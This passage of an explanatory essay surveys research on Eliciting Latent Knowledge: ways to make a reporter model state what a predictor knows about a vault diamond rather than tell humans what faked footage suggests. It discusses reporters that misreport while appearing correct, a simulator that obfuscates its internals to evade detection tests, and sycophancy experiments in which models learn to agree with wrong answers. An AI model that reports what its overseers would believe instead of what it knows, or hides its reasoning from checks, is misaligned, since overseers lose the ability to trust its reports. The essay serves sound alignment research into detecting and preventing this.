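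They would also have to know f′, the effect of the change on the AI's picture. They could learn it by making the change in the human's picture, working out what the camera would then show, and choosing a state in the AI's picture that would produce that video. But if they start from FAKE′, the person believes the cat is real and finds nothing to switch off, so the chosen state still shows a cat and c* passes. The condition therefore has the same dependence on c* as the smoothness idea.

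### Looking for a model of a person

Other contest entries proposed looking inside the reporter for signs that it was simulating a human. As the Alignment Research Center explains, a human simulator has to perform inference in the human's model, so it should work internally like a system built to predict people. Developers could train a second model to predict human behavior from the reporter's internal activity, and treat success as evidence that the reporter is simulating a human. They could also measure how much they had to alter the reporter before it predicted people well, or compare its structure with that of a known predictor of human behavior.

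All of these methods need a definition of "predicting human behavior" that differs from "reporting well". The two are the same on the training data, where the reporter's job is to give the answers that people gave. ARC suggests using either questions that people are unsure about, which the training data leaves out, or other behavior, such as how uncertain people say they are.

The ideal-judge definition makes this separation harder. If her verdict is the correct answer, predicting it and reporting well are the same task, even on hard questions. Developers could still look for signs that the reporter models other things about her, such as how long she takes to decide. But any reporter they detected this way would have given only correct answers, by definition. ARC mentions, in parentheses, that a simulator of people with ever better AI assistance might in fact answer every question correctly.

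The methods also fail against a reporter that hides what it is doing. Cryptographers study ways to scramble a program so that it still works but nobody can adapt any part of it to another purpose. If simulating a human is much simpler than translating, a scrambled human simulator may still be simpler than translating. It could do badly on every additional test of predicting people, and unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch.

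### Why the answers fit together

Christiano and colleagues were more excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11, and a good reporter's answers will usually follow this pattern. The direct translator's answers follow it because the predictor's state does. In a very simple predictor, one neuron might represent the diamond's presence at 10 minutes and another its presence at 11, with a strong connection between them. The human simulator's answers follow it largely because the simulator searches for a story that a person would find consistent. If developers could trace the answers' consistency to this search, that consistency would no longer be evidence that the reporter was translating anything.

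An ideal judge's answers could be consistent both because she reads the predictor's state, which is already mostly consistent, and because she thinks carefully and dislikes contradictions. If the predictor had contradictory beliefs about the diamond, she might resolve them before answering. Her simulator would then be consistent partly because of her, and its answer would no longer report what the predictor believed. We could detect this by examining why the simulator is consistent, even if its answer happened to be right.

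The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted that it couldn't say what a "reason" is. Its later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the same idea to the predictor. The plan is to explain why the camera normally shows a diamond, then check whether that explanation still applies in a new case. Normally the picture stays the same because the diamond's atoms hold their positions against small disturbances. If a thief replaced the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy, the picture would also stay the same, but only because someone had engineered a very large disturbance to leave no trace. The explanation would fail, and the system would raise an alarm. Nobody would have to simulate a judge or decide whether the copy was "the same diamond".

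This plan depends on an adequate notion of explanation, which, according to the essay, ARC did not yet have. There is some experimental evidence on detecting such differences. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested many detectors on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

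### Consulting the predictor

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* gives a simpler account of what is wrong with the human simulator. It considers an AI trained directly on questions and correct human answers, with no predictor. If the answers contain no mistakes, the AI may well learn to figure things out instead of predicting what people think, because predicting people would be an extra step. But it will still fail on questions much harder than those in its training, because it hasn't learned how to answer them. This is a failure of capability, so giving the AI a better goal wouldn't fix it.

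The same goes for a reporter that has a predictor available but works out the answers for itself, since nothing in its training would teach it the fact about transistors. The essay concludes that developers should aim for a reporter structured to look things up in the predictor.

On this account, whether an ideal-judge simulator has the fault depends on how the judge gets her information. If she reads the predictor's state, her simulator consults the predictor to work out what she would read there. If she has only the footage, the plan and ten thousand years of physics, her simulator must redo the physics. Its answers could in principle be just as good. But training on questions that people can answer gives a reporter no way to acquire that physics, so it would probably end up simulating someone who knew much less.

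These two simulators also differ in a way that more capability would not remove. If the predictor has missed a theft, the simulator that reasons from the footage and the plan might still discover it, while the simulator of a judge who only translates would repeat the mistake. If the owner wants honest reports from the predictor, the definition must require answers that depend on the predictor's beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. She doesn't need that requirement if she wants the truth from any source and has some other reason to trust the reporter.

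## Training a model toward an ideal evaluator

The ideal judge is hypothetical, so developers can't train a simulator of her on her own verdicts. ARC's strategies for better labels improve real labellers but don't make them ideal judges. A model therefore has to extrapolate from the verdicts of ordinary evaluators to those of the ideal judge.

The result depends on what kind of mistakes the ordinary evaluators make. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, by Alec Harris and colleagues, reviews some of the evidence. Gradient descent tends to fit simple patterns first, so a model may never learn scattered careless errors. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models avoided some of the weak models' errors but copied others. Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to survive, because a simple rule such as "agree with the user"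 can account for many labels. If the vault's labellers could not detect a good fake, "trust clean footage" would be such a rule, and it would also be the best policy under Friedl and colleagues' theorems about evaluators whose mistakes an agent can learn.

### When the reporter is only nearly right

Any reporter that training produces will be imperfect, so it matters which mistakes it makes. Suppose developers aim for the direct translator and get a reporter that sometimes misinterprets the predictor's state. It might mistake a diamond with an unusual coating for glass, or fail to locate the diamond when the predictor represents the room in an unfamiliar way. These mistakes are not particularly related to how the footage looks.

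Suppose developers try to train a model to simulate the ideal judge. When training gives the model little information about the ideal judge's verdict, its best evidence is what real evaluators say about similar cases, and real evaluators rely on the footage. The model's mistakes should therefore be most common when the footage shows nothing wrong but the diamond is gone.

Take 1,000 invented plans with perfect footage, of which 900 keep the diamond safe and 100 hide a theft. Each reporter makes 20 mistakes.

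| Reporter | Safe plans it rejects | Thefts it approves | Thefts among approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator with scattered mistakes | 18 | 2 | 2 of 884, about 0.2% |
| Judge simulator that falls back on the footage | 0 | 20 | 20 of 920, about 2.2% |

Both reporters are right 98% of the time, but the owner who relies on the simulator is almost ten times as likely to approve a theft.

The vault's AI makes this worse because it searches for plans with good footage, which include the plans that the simulator gets wrong. The translator has a similar weakness if the AI also searches for plans that the reporter calls safe. With enough searching, it will find a plan that the translator misreads. But that plan has to fool the camera and the translator in two different ways, while a single fake can fool both the camera and the simulator.

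The simulator's mistakes are more likely to favor answers that merely look good, but this is only a tendency. A simulator could instead learn to be too suspicious, and a translator that learned from human labels may reproduce some of the labellers' trust in footage.

### Answers that score well in hindsight

Instead of supplying the right answers, people could score the reporter's answers afterwards. Christiano considers a version in which the reporter gives p, a probability distribution over the ways events might have gone, in human terms. A person then sees the observation ω, such as the footage, and gives the score r(p, ω). The reporter he calls InstrumentalAnswer chooses

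the p that maximizes E[r(p, ω)],

where E is the average over the observations that the AI expects, weighted by their probabilities. By definition, no other reporter can expect a higher score.

InstrumentalAnswer can differ from HumanAnswer, which reports what a person would believe after watching the footage, including any doubts. Suppose a cat is out of view and the footage doesn't make clear whether it is under the sofa or behind the curtain. HumanAnswer gives the two places equal probability, while the direct translator reports that the cat is behind the curtain, because the AI has worked this out. Christiano points out that the translator can easily outscore HumanAnswer if the scorer marks down uncertain answers.

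This does not necessarily reward translation, because InstrumentalAnswer can be just as definite. It names whichever place it predicts will score best. If someone has hacked the camera to show a cat in an empty room, it gives the confident answer that there is a cat. Christiano thinks this reporter is about as simple as HumanAnswer and perhaps requires slightly more computation.

In the vault example, suppose the predictor assigns probability 1 to a thief taking the diamond and faking the footage, and a one in ten chance to the scorer detecting the fake. The best-scoring answer is then that the diamond is still there, which repeats the scorer's likely mistake, as in the case of the engineer who approved most programs with leap-year faults. A more careful scorer who checks the video frame by frame might catch three fakes in ten, but InstrumentalAnswer would give the true answer about this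 plan only if she caught more than half.

Even a careful evaluator can't detect a flawless fake, because the footage is the same ω that she would see if the diamond were safe, so r(p, ω) is the same in both cases. Her scrutiny also selects for plans whose fakes have fewer visible flaws. To base the reward on whether the diamond is actually safe, she needs evidence from outside the footage, such as the predictor's internal state.

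### Charging for length and computing time

If two reporters fit the labels equally well, developers can break the tie by charging for something other than errors. A complexity penalty makes a reporter pay for the length of its shortest description, and a time penalty makes it pay for each step of computation. Training then minimizes

errors + λ × length + μ × steps,

where λ and μ set the prices. Christiano and colleagues work through a series of such strategies and conclude that they are insufficient.

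Favoring shorter reporters is a problem because the human simulator needs the human's picture of the world but not c, the translation from the AI's picture into the human's. Christiano notes that c and the AI's picture together mostly determine the human's picture, so a reporter that stores c might be able to shorten its description elsewhere. But people may have arrived at their picture by something like a search for simple models that predict well. If so, the human's picture has a short direct description, and deriving it through c may take a longer one. Christiano found the comparison hard to make precise but thought it very plausible that the human simulator is simpler.

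Penalizing computation time seems more promising, since a translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions while a human simulator has to draw its own from the video. However, *ELK Proposal* credits Leo Gao with a point that suggests this advantage may not last. The length and running time of a translator probably grow with the sophistication of the predictor, while those of a human simulator are fixed. With a sophisticated enough predictor, the human simulator could be both shorter and faster.

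The simulator of a judge who reads the predictor's state has different costs, which depend on when she does her studying.

| Reporter | What it stores | What it computes for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator of a person who watches the footage | A model of the person | What the person infers from the video |
| Direct translator | The translation | The translated state |
| Simulator of a judge who studies the state from scratch | A model of the person | Ten thousand years of study |
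| Simulator of a judge who has finished studying | A model of the person and the translation | The translated state, then what she would say about it |

The third reporter could have a short description, because it needs only a model of a person and an instruction to let her study for ten thousand years. She would work out the translation herself. If c is very long, a complexity penalty alone could favor this reporter over the direct translator. But each answer would take about 500 million times as much simulated thought as watching ten minutes of footage, so even a tiny penalty on computation time would rule it out.

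The fourth reporter answers quickly but has to store what the judge learned. If it stores this in a separate translating stage, as in the containment argument, developers could shorten the reporter by deleting its model of the judge and keeping that stage. So the two penalties together favor translation over simulating this judge. They still may not produce a translator, because the first reporter in the table stores no translation and simulates only a few minutes of thinking.

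### Thinking through a simulated person

Alex Turner's *ELK Proposal* has the predictor do some of its thinking in human terms so that translating into those terms is worthwhile. It assumes that developers have a perfect simulation of the person who labelled the training data, and that this person reasons with a Bayes net. Partway through its work, the predictor has to hand over to the simulated person. An encoder writes the predictor's work so far into the person's net, the person's inference runs for some steps, and a decoder turns the result back into a form the predictor can use. When the predictor has finished, the encoder writes its final state into the person's net, and a reporter reads the answer from there.

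Training rewards both accurate video predictions and correct answers, while the simulated person stays fixed. An encoder could show the person only the predicted video and let them draw their own conclusions. The answers would fit the training data, but the thinking time given to the person would do little to improve the prediction. If an encoder instead gave the person what the predictor had worked out, the person could return inferences useful for the prediction, so Turner hoped that this encoder would have the lower loss.

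The encoder might still translate faithfully during the handover and then switch to simulating a fooled person at the end, when only the answer matters. Turner proposes preventing this by choosing the time and length of the handover at random and letting the person's net run for a while before the reporter reads it. The encoder then has no obvious sign of whether the predictor or the reporter will use the person's conclusions.

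Evan Hubinger found a counterexample that survives this. The encoder computes what some imaginary extra cameras would show and gives those pictures to the simulated person, who in effect becomes a judge with more sensors. In the training cases, the pictures are accurate, so the person's thinking helps the predictor about as much as it would after a real translation. But if an attack would also fool the imaginary cameras, the person concludes that the diamond is safe even though the predictor has registered the theft.

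Turner accepted the counterexample and also worried about how much the scheme depends on the simulated person's intelligence. If the scheme definitely failed with a much less intelligent person, it would be an odd coincidence if it started working reliably somewhere within the human range. Turner was 90% confident that every simple design of this kind has a counterexample.

### Describing a better evaluator

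*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes the idea of an ideal evaluator more literally, pairing each training example with a written description of the evaluator who gave the feedback. When people use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training data. The hope is that the model has learned how answers depend on the evaluator and can extend that pattern to the better one.

In the first experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on slanted political articles. They wrote 3,240 pairs of prompts and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, respond to them in one of four styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained one version of Llama without labels, one with labels that matched the slant, and one with shuffled labels, to check whether the extra text alone made a difference. They then asked each version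 for "unbiased" writing, a label that no training example had carried, and tested whether it treated opposite sides of an issue equally well.

The model trained with correct labels was even-handed on 64.8% of the test pairs, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled ones. The original model, which was also asked to be unbiased but had no fine-tuning, reached 82.0%. Training on the slanted articles had therefore made the model much less even-handed, and correct labels reversed a little less than half of that drop. Harris and colleagues argue that the original model can't show whether a method recovers from biased data, because it never saw any. The original model also refused requests far more often. They treat the results as only a rough guide, since the grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles and may have favored its style.

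The second experiment used sums. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to say whether it was right. The reward depended on s, the evaluator's suggestibility:

| User's answer | Reward for saying "right" | Reward for saying "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, the evaluator's suggestibility, s, ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Above 1, agreeing with a wrong answer earned more reward than correcting it. The researchers then tested the model with a label for an evaluator of zero suggestibility. The model trained without labels averaged 47.9% false agreement and 51.5% accuracy, while the one trained with correct labels averaged 21.6% and 73.8%. The model learned to follow the label in six of the nine runs with correct labels, but in the other three it stayed about as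 agreeable as the original model.

The formula helps explain why training without labels achieved so little. If the values of s were evenly spread, they averaged 1, so the model could expect the same reward for agreeing with a wrong answer as for correcting it. The formula also makes the extrapolation less impressive, because training evaluators with s below 1 already gave more reward for the truth. The model with labels only had to keep doing at s = 0 what had earned the most reward at 0.6. By contrast, an ideal judge of the transistor attack would reward an answer that no evaluator in the training data would have rewarded.

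Correct answers to sums also can't show whether a model adds the numbers and reports the result or predicts what a strict marker would say, because both methods give the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers need a question on which the truth and the marker's verdict differ. They can create one for an ordinary evaluator by describing someone who doesn't know a fact that the researchers and the model both know. For the ideal evaluator, they would need a question that she gets right and every available human gets wrong, but then nobody could mark the model's answer. A language model asked for her verdict on the transistor attack might instead give a very careful expert's answer, because it learned what an ideal evaluator is from text that people wrote.

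### Separating what people say from what is true

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train a model that explains what people say without imitating them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for this "Scientist AI". The first step is to rewrite the training data so that each record is either a fact or a "communication act", which records that a certain person or organization said something at a certain time. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts, and nearly everything else becomes a communication act. For example, "The Earth is flat" would enter the data only as something that the Flat Earth Society said.

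Few records outside science and mathematics would count as facts, so the model might never learn to use the factual form on other subjects. To prevent this, whenever the data shows that somebody wrote X, training includes "X is true" as a possible explanation and requires the model to give it a probability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio contrasts this with ordinary language models, which can be asked only how some person would respond. Users of the Scientist AI would ask their questions in the factual form.

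A simple calculation shows how the two forms could give different answers. It starts with a 50% chance that the Earth is flat. If the society's members would say the Earth is flat whether or not it was true, a thousand of their statements leave the chance at 50%. If a surveyor who is right nine times out of ten then says the Earth is round, the chance that it is flat falls to 10%. A second, independent surveyor who agrees lowers it to about 1%. A model that only imitated the most common statement would still output that the Earth is flat.

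The target of training is the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

the probability that a perfect reasoner would give to statement y in context x after starting from the prior P₀ and learning the data Dₙ. This reasoner is a kind of ideal judge, but nobody has to collect her verdicts, because the training objective measures how well the model's probabilities fit and explain the data. Nor do her verdicts define the truth. Bengio and colleagues say that she can be mistaken if the data is too thin or the prior is bad.

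In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same plan, Bengio says the plan does not fully solve ELK. He argues that with enough data and computing power, people could trust the model when it confidently called something true or false. But it might answer "unknown" about things it could have worked out. He considers this enough for safety, since people can refuse any plan when the model's answer is uncertain. An owner who followed this rule would keep her diamond, though she would reject some good plans.

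That assurance depends on what the model's statements mean. Suppose the data contains many statements by guards that a diamond is in its room. The intended explanation is that the diamond is there. A rival explanation is that anyone who checked would conclude that it was there. The two differ only when a theft fools everyone who checks, and in those cases the guards' statements fit the rival explanation. If the model's variable for "the diamond is in the room" had the rival meaning, the model would answer a factual question about the diamond as a human simulator would.

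Bengio and colleagues expect a model to learn the intended meaning rather than the rival one because real facts give compact causal explanations that hold across many sources. One fact about the diamond would account for the guards' reports, the weight on the pedestal and what a jeweler later finds. They present this as an assumption that needs empirical testing. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), ordinary language models with enough training acquire an abstract representation of truth that doesn't depend on the style of the text. But the paper also describes the "truth" they encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data, which is closer to the rival meaning.

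When an audience member asked what might be hardest, Bengio cited the risk that the meanings of these variables would drift. He suggested checking the variables against what a normal language model would say. This test could catch a variable whose meaning had drifted on everyday questions. It would be less useful for the transistor attack, because normal language models learned to use words from people who could not have detected the attack.

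The paper's main result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose misjudgments would let serious harm past a safety check:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same loss, before training favors any of them. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues do not measure either number, but they argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards the model for the effects of its answers.

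They also say that this guarantee does not require a full solution to ELK, and acknowledge that the model might have beliefs it cannot express in words. In the vault example, those could include whatever the predictor has in place of the concept of a diamond.

The plan has not yet produced experimental results on separating facts from claims. The 2026 paper lists what the separation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and none of the papers on LawZero's research page tests it on a trained model. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that the next step was a "scrappy" early system, which probably would not meet all the mathematical conditions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
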